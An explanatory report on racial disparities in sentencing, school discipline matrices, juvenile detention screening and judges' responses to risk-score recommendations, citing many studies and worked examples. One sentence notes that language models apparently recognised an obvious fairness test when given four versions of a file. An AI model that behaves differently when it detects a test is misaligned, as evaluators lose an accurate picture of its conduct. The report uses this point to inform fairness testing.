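- Most of the extra cases seem to have come from below 280 grams. This suggests that prosecutors were raising quantities to reach the threshold, and not lowering them as part of a deal.
- Before 2010, the recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically across racial groups, so a difference in how much people sold probably doesn't explain the gap.
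- Only about 20 to 30 per cent of prosecutors were responsible. Those who had clustered cases at a threshold in one district tended to do so again after moving to another.

One weakness is that there were only 544 white defendants after 2010, so 1.7 per cent is about nine people. Tuttle tested whether chance could explain the gap by randomly assigning white defendants to the 280-gram range at the rates seen among Black and Hispanic defendants. A gap as large as the real one appeared in only six of 500 attempts. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although the gap's exact size is uncertain.

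Tuttle also found that the disparity was concentrated in states where people more often searched Google for a racist slur. This is consistent with racial prejudice, but a state-level pattern can't show why any individual prosecutor chose a number. The prosecutors' files don't record defendants' race, so Tuttle had to estimate it when studying individual prosecutors.

A change in the rules of evidence seems to have helped. In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury must find any fact that triggers a mandatory minimum proved beyond reasonable doubt. Previously, a judge could decide that the fact was more likely than not. The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams in the prosecutors' files fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011–13 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–16. It also dropped around the date of the ruling, although the estimates of that drop are imprecise. If an AI assistant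 recommends a sanction based on a fact that someone else has entered, the standard of proof for that fact may matter as much as anything in the recommendation.

### Judges' share of the gap

There is also evidence that judges treat Black and white offenders differently. Rhodes and colleagues compared Black and white offenders in the same cell of the guidelines grid between 2005 and 2012. Sentences for white men became more lenient, but Black men benefited less, and the gap grew by an amount similar to Yang's estimate.

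Rhodes and colleagues found no matching trend in prosecutors' behaviour. Black defendants received mandatory minimums more often throughout, but the rate hardly changed for either group. This conflicts somewhat with Fischman and Schanzenbach's account of the years after 2007. If Rhodes and colleagues are right, prosecutors could explain why there was a gap, while judges explain why it grew. They also found that some judges had a much larger racial gap than others. Since courts assign cases more or less at random, it is hard to attribute those differences to prosecutors. But the study begins after *Booker*, so it can't show whether the decision caused the gap to grow.

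The Commission's later reports suggest that judges also contribute to racial gaps. In its 2017 report, Black men's sentences were 19.1 per cent longer than those of similar white men, according to Fremon's *Black Men Receive 20 Percent Longer Sentences Than White Men*. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Sentencing Commission Finds Black Men Receive Longer Sentences Than White Men* reports that Black men were 21.2 per cent less likely than white men to get a sentence below the guideline range when the judge acted without a request from the prosecutor.

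In its latest demographic report, published in 2023, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that Black men's sentences in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 were 13.4 per cent longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 11.2 per cent longer. When it left out people who got probation, the gaps fell to 4.7 and 1.9 per cent. Most of the overall difference therefore seems to come from who went to prison at all, rather than from how long prison terms were.

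The ABA Journal's *Black prisoners are given longer sentences than whites, study says* reports that an earlier Commission analysis, which also left out probation, put the gap for Black men at 14.5 per cent. The fall to 4.7 per cent is encouraging if the two figures are comparable. But both cover only sentenced defendants, so they can't show whether prosecutors were more willing to drop cases against white defendants.

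### Measuring from the first report

Rhodes and colleagues defend studies that start from the guideline range because it is useful to know whether judges treat similar files alike. Starr and Rehavi accept that this is one part of the question. Both sides largely agree that such a study can't show whether people who did the same thing receive the same punishment. To find that out, researchers have to measure disparity from the first report to the final outcome.

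Even arrest records miss some bias, because biased policing can affect them just as it affects criminal records. Starr and Rehavi also warn that strict limits on prosecutors could shift power back to the police, whose decisions are even harder to observe. In a school, the equivalent first step is the teacher's decision about whether to write a referral and what to call the incident.

The same applies to any trial of an AI assistant that recommends punishments. A court or school would need to keep the original account of each incident, the charge or category someone chose, the assistant's recommendation and the final sanction. It would also need records of the cases officials dropped, because early leniency often means there is no sentence to study.

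## Discipline codes and screening tools in schools and juvenile courts

Schools and juvenile courts have their own versions of sentencing guidelines. Many school districts publish a matrix of permitted penalties, and juvenile court staff use scoring sheets to decide which children to lock up before a hearing. These tools mostly limit the choice of sanction. In schools, much of the racial gap in punishment arises before that choice, because teachers send Black pupils to the principal far more often than white pupils. Several studies suggest that principals punish Black pupils more harshly for the same incident, but the difference is usually small and explains little of the overall gap.

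### How a discipline matrix works

A discipline matrix lists the responses a principal may choose for each level of offence, usually with harsher ones for pupils who have been in trouble before. This example is invented and much simpler than a real matrix. In-school suspension means spending the day in a separate room at school.

| Level | Examples | First incident | Second incident | Third incident |
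|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad language, noncompliance | Conference or detention | Detention or 1 day of in-school suspension | 1 to 3 days of in-school suspension |
| 2 | Insubordination, disruption | Detention or 1 to 2 days of in-school suspension | 1 to 2 days of suspension, in or out of school | 1 to 5 days out of school |
| 3 | Fighting | 1 to 3 days out of school | 3 to 5 days out of school | 5 to 10 days out of school |

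Suppose a boy swears at his teacher. If she refers him for "bad language" and it is his first incident, the principal can give him at most a detention. If she refers him for "insubordination" over the same words and he already has two referrals, the principal can suspend him for five days.

*Discipline Beyond Suspensions* (Lee, Liu and Penner, 2026) studies the discipline code of a district of about 70,000 pupils in the American South. The code has 34 rules in four levels, from noncompliance to offences such as arson and possession of weapons. Whoever writes the referral picks one rule, and an administrator then picks one or more of 47 responses.

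The level of the offence only loosely predicted the response. Administrators suspended pupils from school in 11 per cent of level 1 cases and gave only guidance, usually a conference, in 35 per cent. At levels 3 and 4 combined, they suspended pupils in 47 per cent of cases and gave only guidance in 19 per cent. Some of this variation is reasonable, because the same rules cover six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds. In high schools, nearly 80 per cent of the most serious referrals ended in suspension.

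Administrators seldom used most of the milder options. Just over half of all referrals ended in a single punishment with no guidance. Restitution and restorative discipline made up 0.7 per cent of all actions, although ChatGPT readily suggested restorative practices for swearing in the Duquesne study. Lee and colleagues suggest that administrators may assume teachers have tried everything milder before writing a referral, but nobody knows how often teachers have done so.

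### The gap at the referral stage

In the same district, Black pupils made up 42 per cent of enrolment, 62 per cent of referred pupils and about 74 per cent of out-of-school suspensions. (In the paper's text, 74 per cent is the share of Black pupils' referrals that led to suspension, but that can't be right, since only 17 per cent of all actions were suspensions.) The gap grew at both stages, but it grew more at referral, before an administrator had used the matrix.

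Liu, Hayes and Gershenson (2021), in *From Referrals to Suspensions*, found something similar in a large California district. Within the same school, Black pupils were 12 percentage points more likely than white pupils to get at least one referral in a year, and 4 points more likely to be suspended. Black pupils' referrals also led to suspension more often. Only about 5 per cent of the district's referrals led to suspension, so the consequences of a referral evidently differ greatly between districts.

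A racial gap in referrals isn't proof of bias, because some pupils may misbehave more, but the types of offence with the largest gaps suggest it. EdNC's *Eraceing inequities* cites research in which racial gaps were larger for subjective offences, such as disruption and insubordination, than for offences with clearer definitions, such as fighting or possessing drugs. Two teachers can easily disagree about whether a pupil was insubordinate, but it's usually obvious whether he had drugs in his bag.

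The free text in a referral may also differ by race. *What Does and Doesn't Work* (Skiba, Bookser and Jordan, 2026) describes an AI-assisted study of more than 3.5 million discipline records, in which teachers wrote longer and more emotional descriptions of incidents involving Black pupils, especially Black girls. Those incidents may have been worse, but if they weren't, a principal or an AI assistant reading the file would mistake the teacher's irritation for a fact about the child.

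### How much of the gap behaviour explains

Some researchers and commentators argue that Black pupils get more suspensions mainly because they misbehave more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *School Discipline Disparities and Education*, a letter from a free-market think tank, relies on a 2014 study by John Paul Wright and others, which found the gap "completely accounted for" by pupils' earlier problem behaviour. The Institute for Family Studies' *The black white divide in suspensions* stresses family background, reporting that adjusting for family structure shrinks the gap by about 55 per cent. It also reports that 12 per cent of Black pupils living with both married birth parents had been suspended, compared with 28 per cent of other Black pupils.

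The family figures are hard to interpret because family structure isn't a measure of behaviour. Children from less stable homes may well misbehave more, but principals may also go easier on pupils whose two parents are likely to complain, which would produce the same figures.

Wright's finding had real influence. According to Huang (2020), in *Prior problem behaviors do not account for the racial suspension gap*, it was a key part of the case for withdrawing federal guidance in 2018 that had aimed to reduce suspensions. Huang reanalysed the same national survey, which followed children from kindergarten to eighth grade, and concluded that Wright's result came mostly from leaving pupils out. Many children had no complete set of teacher ratings for the early grades, so adding those ratings to the analysis removed a third of the sample. Huang, in *Prior problem behavior and suspensions*, published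 the code and the results of each step:

| Pupils in the analysis | Early behaviour ratings included? | Black-white gap in ever being suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 4,360 | No | 10 points |
| 2,892 with complete ratings | No | 5 points |
| The same 2,892 | Yes | 4 points |

Most of the fall from 10 points to 4 happened before the ratings entered the analysis. The pupils who dropped out of the sample were more often Black and more often suspended than those who remained. When Huang instead used fifth-grade ratings, which kept 3,946 pupils in the sample, Black pupils' odds of suspension fell from 86 per cent to 67 per cent higher than white pupils'.

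This convincingly rebuts "completely accounted for", but it doesn't show that behaviour is irrelevant. The raw gap in the survey was 21 points, and all three rows in the table are already adjusted for reports of fighting, cheating and stealing, along with poverty, school grades and other factors. Behaviour could explain part of the fall from 21 points to 10. But if teachers rate Black pupils' behaviour too harshly, adjusting for those ratings hides bias, much as adjusting for the charge does in studies of sentencing.

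Other surveys also show a large racial gap in suspensions and expulsions after adjusting for behaviour. In *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion*, Owens and McLanahan (2020) used teachers' and parents' reports to measure behaviour when children entered kindergarten, before most had been in trouble at school. They attributed 46 per cent of the gap to different treatment and support of children who behaved similarly, 21 per cent to differences between schools and 9 per cent to behaviour (the last two figures are from Brown University's *Teacher treatment of students factors into racial gap in school suspensions*). In another study, described by Penn State, Black pupils had received almost twice as many suspensions by the end of eighth grade as otherwise similar white pupils.

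All of this evidence is correlational. A rating of a child at age five doesn't show what she did in a particular incident at eight, so to separate bias from behaviour, researchers need to compare pupils who did much the same thing.

### Pupils involved in the same incident

One way to do this is to compare the punishments given to a Black and a white pupil involved in the same incident, so that the school, the administrator and the circumstances are the same for both.

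Shi and Zhu (2022), in *Equal time for equal crime?*, compared pupils involved in the same incident, using records from every public school in North Carolina from 2008 to 2018. Overall, 62 per cent of Black pupils' referrals and 53 per cent of white pupils' led to suspension. When one Black and one white pupil were in the same incident, the Black pupil was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be suspended, about 6 per cent of the overall gap in the chance of suspension after a referral. The Black pupil's suspension was also 0.047 days longer on average, about 12 per cent of the overall gap in length. Shi and Zhu found no difference between Hispanic and white pupils.

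Even in the same incident, one pupil may have started the fight or have a longer disciplinary record than the other. Among pupils with no earlier referrals, the gap in suspension length remained at 0.040 days, so differences in record are unlikely to explain it. The gap in the chance of suspension was no longer statistically significant in that group, but the sample was also much smaller.

Shi and Zhu then followed individual Black pupils across several incidents. A pupil's chance of suspension, relative to that of the other pupil involved, was 0.5 percentage points higher when the other pupil was white than when the other pupil was Black. This helps rule out the explanation that some pupils are always the more aggressive one, though the same pupil could still behave differently with different people.

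Liu and colleagues made the same comparison in California and found a larger difference, about 2 percentage points. Few pupils there were suspended, so this gap meant that Black pupils were 67 per cent more likely to be suspended than white pupils in the same incident. The difference appeared only in high schools. Barrett, McEachin and colleagues had earlier used the method to study fights in Louisiana. In *Disparities in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (2017), they found that Black pupils' suspensions were about 0.05 days longer than white pupils'.

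Lee and colleagues compared the punishments that Black and white pupils received for the same fight. Black pupils were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be suspended and 0.5 points more likely to have the school's police officer involved, while white pupils were more likely to get nothing worse than a loss of privileges. The differences in suspension and police involvement were only marginally significant, even with 1,823 fights between pupils of different races, so they need to be replicated elsewhere.

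### When comparing pupils side by side hides the gap

Raze and Waddell (2024), in *Does the salience of race mitigate gaps in disciplinary outcomes?*, studied boys' fights in Washington State and found no significant racial gap in discipline within the same fight. The state defines "fighting without major injury" fairly narrowly, excluding minor tussles and any fight after which someone needed professional medical care.

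But the study did find a racial gap in punishment between different fights. In high schools, boys of colour who fought each other got suspensions about two-thirds of a day longer than white boys who fought each other. When a boy of colour fought a white boy, he got about the same punishment as boys in an all-white fight.

Raze and Waddell think that administrators take more care to be even-handed when they deal with a white pupil and a pupil of colour at the same time. If so, studies of these mixed incidents underestimate bias, because they cover only the cases in which administrators are most careful. Language models may behave the same way, since they recognised an obvious fairness test when Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four versions of one file.

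Comparing different fights gives weaker evidence of bias than comparing boys in the same fight, because fights between boys of colour could be more violent on average and still fall within the state's definition. Adjusting for the boys' records, school results and family income hardly changed the gap, but none of these measures how violent a fight was.

| Study | Incidents compared | Gap in the chance of suspension within the same incident |
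|---|---|---|
| Shi and Zhu | North Carolina, all types of offence | 0.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues | A California district, all types of offence | About 2 points |
| Lee and colleagues | A Southern district, fights | 2.5 points, marginally significant |
| Raze and Waddell | Washington State, boys' fights | No significant gap |

The first three rows compare Black and white pupils, and the last compares all pupils of colour with white pupils. Together, the studies make it likely that some administrators are biased, but they also suggest that most of the gap would remain even if administrators treated pupils equally within each incident.

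### Do narrower penalty ranges reduce bias?

The closest evidence on this question comes from Shi and Zhu, who studied school districts in North Carolina. The districts set minimum and maximum responses for each offence. Shi and Zhu called an offence "objective" if the range was narrow, as for skipping school, and "subjective" if it was wide, as for insubordination. For subjective offences, Black pupils were 0.5 percentage points more likely to be suspended than white pupils involved in the same incident. For objective offences, the difference was 0.1 percentage points and not statistically significant.

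This is what we'd expect if limits on discretion reduce bias, but the evidence isn't strong. The gap in suspension length was about the same for subjective offences (0.055 days) and objective ones (0.06 days), although only the gap for subjective offences was statistically significant. Insubordination also differs from truancy in many ways besides its penalty range. A better test would follow one offence before and after a district narrowed the offence's penalty range, and compare the change with districts that kept theirs the same.

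The studies also disagree about which offences show the most bias. Liu and colleagues found a gap in all types of incident, while Lee and colleagues found one mainly in fights. When Lee and colleagues compared pupils referred under the same rule in the same school, they found few racial differences across the 34 rules. They suggest that administrators' discretion may work differently from teachers'. That seems plausible, because vague words such as "defiance" matter most when a teacher decides whether to refer a pupil. In a fight, the referral is nearly automatic, and the administrator has to judge how dangerous each pupil is.

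### Bias that appears at the second offence

Psychologists have tested teachers much as researchers test language models. In *Two strikes* (Okonofua and Eberhardt, 2015), teachers read a school record of two minor incidents, one of insubordination and one of disrupting class. The pupil had either a stereotypically Black name, such as Darnell or Deshawn, or a stereotypically white one, such as Greg or Jake. Teachers rated each incident as they read it, including how severe and irritating it was (Stanford University, 2015).

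After the first incident, the teachers gave about the same answers for both pupils. After the second, Mother Jones reports, they wanted harsher discipline for the Black pupil, just over 5 on a seven-point scale compared with just over 4 for the white pupil. In a follow-up with more than 200 teachers, participants were also more likely to see a pattern in the Black pupil's behaviour and to imagine suspending him one day.

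Because only the name differed, the experiment gives good causal evidence of bias in teachers' judgements. It's weaker evidence about actual suspensions, because the ratings had no real consequences and principals usually make the decision. But *School deferred* (Jarvis and Okonofua, 2021) reports a similar experiment with principals, who also wanted harsher discipline for Black pupils and more often labelled them troublemakers.

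Any matrix that gets harsher with each referral can magnify differences in how often teachers refer pupils. In a hypothetical example, every pupil in two groups is defiant in the same way three times in a year. Teachers refer 60 per cent of these incidents in group A and 40 per cent in group B, and the matrix requires suspension at the third referral. In group A, 21.6 per cent of pupils will be suspended (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 6.4 per cent in group B (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Teachers are 1.5 times as likely to refer an incident in group A, but its pupils are 3.4 times as likely to be suspended, even though the principal follows the matrix exactly.

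It might help to require someone to talk to the pupil before deciding on a punishment. In *When policy and psychology meet*, Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond (2020) had 243 teachers read about a boy called Darnell or Greg who slammed his late pass on the desk and, three days later, called the teacher "crazy". Some of the teachers first read that pupils' behaviour and relationships with teachers can improve, and then, between the two incidents, read about a conversation in which the boy said he sometimes wondered if anyone cared about him.

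These teachers were less likely to call Darnell a troublemaker or to expect him to be suspended later. They also wanted somewhat milder discipline for him, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that the method reduced racial inequality in discipline decisions is too strong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the other reading. Still, a discipline code could require such a conversation, from which the principal would learn facts that a referral often lacks.

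### What other school rules limit

Schools and juvenile courts have tried several kinds of structure, and each leaves different choices open:

| Tool | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-tolerance rule | The penalty for a listed offence | Whether to report the incident, and what to call it |
| Ban on suspension for defiance | One penalty for one offence | Whether to call the same conduct "disruption", and which other penalty to use |
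| Discipline matrix | The range of penalties for each offence and record | Referral, category, and the choice within the range |
| Threat assessment guidelines | How staff investigate a threat | Which remarks to report, and whether the pupil meant them |
| Detention screening | How the charge and record count towards custody before the hearing | The charge, and whether to override the score |
| Disposition matrix | The recommended range of outcomes in juvenile court | The charge, parts of the risk assessment, and whether to follow the recommendation |

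Zero tolerance, the strictest of these, requires the principal to suspend or expel a pupil for a listed offence whatever the circumstances, rather like a mandatory minimum sentence. In theory, this should prevent favouritism. But Skiba and colleagues report that suspensions and expulsions rose dramatically as states and districts adopted these policies in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that racial disparities grew significantly. They wrote for a coalition that campaigns against such policies. Other things also changed in those years, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the increase zero tolerance caused.

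But there are good reasons to think it would widen the gap. If a penalty is automatic, the principal can't correct for bias in who gets reported, so that bias carries over into who gets punished. Schools also chose whether to adopt the policy, and those that mostly serve pupils of colour and poor pupils were more likely to do so (Brown University, 2019). This can produce a racial gap even if every principal treats all pupils at their own school alike.

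Many districts have since limited suspension for "willful defiance". Los Angeles combined a ban on these suspensions with restorative justice. Lee and colleagues cite a study of that reform, and others on restorative justice, in which Black pupils remained more likely than white pupils to be suspended. Some of these studies found that the reforms helped white pupils more. A Black pupil who avoids a suspension is still better off, even if the gap stays the same. But a district could reduce suspensions without achieving equal treatment, or vice versa.

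A ban on one penalty for one offence is also easy to get around. A teacher who would have written "defiance" can write "disruption", and a principal can use in-school suspension, which administrators in the district Lee and colleagues studied already used more often than sending pupils home. A district that counted only suspensions for defiance would miss these changes. To detect them, it would have to count every category of referral and every kind of removal from class, by race, before and after the ban.

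Threat assessment guidelines mainly structure the investigation, not the penalty. A pupil who shouts "I'm going to kill you" during a basketball game might be expelled under a strict zero-tolerance rule. Under threat assessment, a team that typically includes an administrator and a counsellor interviews him and the witnesses to find out whether he has a plan, a weapon or a lasting grievance. An apology may settle it if he was just angry. If he meant it, the team warns the intended victim and makes a plan to prevent violence.

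This should help with the shortage of facts that makes a vague referral so open to bias. But the team still has to judge whether the pupil meant what he said, and stereotypes about who is dangerous could easily affect that judgement. The guidelines also can't help a pupil whose teacher reported his joke but laughed off an identical one from someone else.

### Screening children for detention

When police arrest a child, someone has to decide within hours whether to hold the child until the hearing. Many juvenile courts use a screening instrument for this, a checklist that adds up points for the charge and the child's record. Suppose an instrument recommends release for 0 to 9 points, supervision at home for 10 to 14, and detention for 15 or more. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.)

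A boy is arrested after a fight in which he took another boy's phone:

| Factor | If police call it assault | If police call it robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Current charge | 5 | 10 |
| One earlier finding of guilt | 2 | 2 |
| Already on probation | 3 | 3 |
| Missed a court date in the past year | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 16 |
| Recommendation | Supervision at home | Detention |

The score is the same whoever adds it up, which prevents some arbitrary decisions. But the police officer's choice of charge determines whether this boy goes home. His other points depend on his record, which uneven policing can affect, as it can in the federal sentencing grid.

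Staff can also override the score, usually by giving a reason and getting a supervisor's approval. Imagine 100 Black and 100 white children whose scores recommend release. Staff detain 20 of the Black children and 10 of the white children anyway:

| Stated reason for the override | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| No parent came to collect the child | 12 | 4 |
| Staff thought the child was dangerous | 8 | 6 |
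| Total | 20 | 10 |

Black children are twice as likely to be detained against the recommendation, but in eight of the ten extra detentions the stated reason is that a parent didn't turn up. A court that saw only the totals might send its staff on a course about bias, when phoning a grandmother or driving the child home would do more good. The stated reasons don't rule out bias, though, because staff may have waited four hours for one child's mother and 20 minutes for another's. Override figures by race and reason therefore describe the pattern without proving its cause, but a court can use them to decide where to look. It can produce them only if staff have to record why they rejected the score.

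### Florida's disposition matrix

Florida gives its juvenile probation officers a matrix to help them decide which disposition, the equivalent of a sentence, to recommend to the judge. The matrix combines the seriousness of the offence with the child's assessed risk of reoffending, and each cell lists a range of suggested options, from diversion from court to a locked residential programme. The judge makes the final decision.

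Using a disposition matrix is close to what an AI assistant would do if asked to recommend a punishment within fixed limits, so it matters how one tests whether the matrix works. The obvious method is to compare young people whose disposition fell inside the suggested range with those whose disposition fell outside it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of the 800 inside the range reoffend, and 35 per cent of the 200 outside it. That difference alone would not show that following the matrix prevents crime.

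But judges may ignore recommendations mostly when they know something that the risk assessment leaves out, such as a feud with a local gang. Those 200 young people might have reoffended at a rate of 35 per cent whatever the judge ordered, in which case following the matrix would have prevented no reoffending. Adjusting for the risk score wouldn't solve this, because the score doesn't include the feud.

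Researchers should also report results separately for young people who got harsher dispositions than the matrix suggests and those who got milder ones. Months in an institution may harm a boy who gets a harsher disposition, while one who gets a milder disposition has more time at liberty in which to reoffend. A single average for everyone outside the range mixes these effects. Researchers should start counting reoffences when each young person is back in the community.

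Random assignment of cases would allow a much better test, as it did in Yang's study of federal judges. Researchers could compare reoffending in cases heard by judges who nearly always follow the matrix with reoffending in cases heard by judges who follow it only half the time. The judges who follow it more closely might also differ in other ways, such as by holding more review hearings.

The same data could show whether judges exceed the recommended range more often for Black children than for white children in the same cell. If they do, bias is one possible reason, and requiring written explanations might help. Even if they don't, the matrix could still pass on any bias in the charge or the child's record.

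## What judges do when a risk score comes with a recommendation

Adult courts set bail and choose sentences using checklists much like the ones juvenile courts use for detention. Several American studies have examined what judges did when a checklist came with a recommendation they were free to reject. The recommendations changed many decisions, but judges also rejected them often, and their rejections followed patterns. In Virginia, judges were more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. Evidence from both Virginia and Kentucky suggests that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants from recommendations of leniency.

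### From a checklist to a recommended action

A risk score is usually a points total used to rank people by their chance of reoffending or missing court. From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky used twelve questions to score people awaiting trial. McKay (2025) lists the questions in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

| Factor | Possible points | Dan |
|---|---|---|
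| No verified local address, or under a year in the area | 2 | 0 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 1 |
| Current charge is one of the more serious felonies | 1 | 0 |
| Another case was already pending | 7 | 7 |
| Missed court before in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court before for a traffic offence | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
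| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

Kentucky classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, so Dan was high risk. If a court officer had managed to confirm that he had a job, he would have been moderate risk. The officer told the judge only the level, over the phone, so the judge wouldn't have known that Dan was one point from moderate risk. The judge decided within a few minutes.

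Most of these tools are simple point systems, not language models. Kentucky's staff chose the points by fitting a statistical model to the state's old cases, and anyone could then add them up by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, which over 40 US counties use, adds up nine factors. COMPAS is more complicated, with hundreds of inputs, but it isn't a language model either.

A risk score doesn't determine what a judge should do. Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges could hear a defendant's risk level but got no advice based on it. Then a new law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum defendants must post to leave jail before trial. The cutoff between moderate and high risk, 14 points, therefore became the threshold for the recommendation.

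The threshold of 14 was a policy choice that Kentucky's legislators made because they wanted fewer people in jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that 90 per cent of cases scored below 14, although judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32 per cent. A threshold of 4 would have roughly matched what judges were already doing. Legislators who wanted more people in jail could have used the same checklist with a threshold of 2. Better data might improve the ranking of defendants, but it couldn't show how many people a state should jail to prevent one more crime.

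### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. If a person convicted of a nonviolent felony had a low score, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the guideline range. Judges could reject either recommendation. A Virginia statute, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, now requires a judicial officer to make the final decision on sentencing and release.

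*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The tool led to no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a threshold, who were about equally risky but got different recommendations. It found that nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders just above their threshold were 6 points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 per cent longer, so recommendations can also make judges harsher.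 Still, fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whose scores qualified them for an alternative got one.

Judges were more lenient with people who had low scores but gave longer sentences to people with high scores, so incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't fall overall. The draft found no robust evidence that crime fell either, as it should have if the tool had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less as time went on.

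Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score in almost every risk tool. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old for the same act. After Virginia adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Young defendants' sentences rose by 12 per cent relative to older defendants' sentences, compared with 53 per cent in the simulation.

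The judges may have known that a young man was likely to steal again but thought he deserved another chance. A researcher who looked only at reoffending might mistake such a decision for a poor prediction. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies ignored this possibility and so exaggerated both judges' errors and the likely benefits of risk tools. Reoffending was also hard to predict, since even under ideal conditions Stevenson and Doleac's own predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in it.

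The published version presents strict adherence a little more favourably than the draft did. Its abstract lists less incarceration as a benefit and longer sentences for the young as a drawback, and it doesn't mention race. The draft emphasised the longer sentences for the young and added that racial gaps might have widened slightly, though that result wasn't robust.

The draft's findings on race were mixed. Black defendants had much higher scores than other defendants, but the tool had no detectable effect on racial gaps statewide. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts where the tool influenced judges most, the gap between Black and white defendants grew. This was partly because of the difference in scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the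 same score.

Statewide averages can hide large differences in how judges used the tool. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that its use in Virginia varied widely and that judges were divided over whether they should use it at all.

### Did following the tool prevent reoffending?

Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho of Tulane University reached more favourable conclusions about the same state. Ho studied over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny, according to Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. Virginia's scoring tool, which the university calls AI, has little in common with ChatGPT.

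Ho found that recommending an alternative to incarceration made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid it, by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. The recommendation also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall fall in incarceration, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Ho's results, because people with low scores could benefit even if judges became harsher with everyone else.

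Judges have long sentenced women more leniently than men, and the recommendations also narrowed that gap. But judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants. Black offenders were 6 per cent less likely to get an alternative to incarceration than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were about a month longer. Ho found that judges otherwise treated Black and white defendants with the same scores about equally harshly, so the racial gap appeared mainly when judges rejected recommended leniency.

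Ho concludes that following the tool's recommendations reduces both incarceration and crime. Among offenders for whom the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14 per cent reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with 25.71 per cent when the judge jailed them instead.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because judges may have jailed people for risks that the score leaves out. The simple test of Florida's disposition matrix has the same flaw.

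Stevenson and Doleac's draft also provides direct evidence about the effect of jail in Virginia. It used the thresholds to compare similar people whose chances of being locked up differed only because of a point or two. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after the sentence. If that also holds for Ho's low-risk offenders, the people judges jailed would have reoffended even more often on probation. For example, if jail had lowered their reoffending rate by 5 percentage points, their rate on probation would have been about 31 per cent. That is 17 points above the rate for the people judges diverted, and the whole difference would have to come from judges' choices about whom to jail.

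This result isn't conclusive, because it applies best to people near the threshold and includes the time they spent locked up, when they could hardly reoffend. Jail could still make some people more likely to commit crimes after release, for instance because they lost their jobs. But Ho's raw comparison can't show that it did, and may even be a sign that judges were fairly good at spotting low-scoring people who would reoffend.

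The same caution applies to Ho's racial finding. Judges might have rejected leniency for reasons that the data don't include, and those reasons might have been more common in Black defendants' cases. It would help to compare the reoffending rates of Black and white offenders whom judges jailed against the recommendation. If the Black offenders reoffended much less often, that would suggest judges had jailed them on weaker grounds.

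### How Kentucky's judges responded

Kentucky's 2011 law had a large effect at first. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor and Doleac's co-author, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges went back to their old habits.

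The law also freed fewer people before trial than the fall in money bail suggests. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that pretrial release would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4. That is less than the 13-point fall in money bail partly because some people who no longer had to pay would have found the money and been released anyway.

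Judges may have changed their decisions because the scores gave them new information about defendants or because the tool now recommended an action. Most studies can't separate these effects, because courts usually introduce the score and the recommendation together. Kentucky was already using the scores before the law added a recommendation, and it kept calculating them the same way. Albright used this to isolate the effect of the recommendation, with records of about 131,000 cases.

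High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, and judges treated them about the same throughout. Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A simple comparison gives a first estimate that this rate rose by 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants.

Albright also looked at defendants close to the threshold, in three steps:

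1. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.
2. Some of that gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and more of the people above the line had felony convictions. Before the law, when neither group got a recommendation, the gap was 6.5 points.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Only 16 per cent of people with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of nearly 40 per cent.

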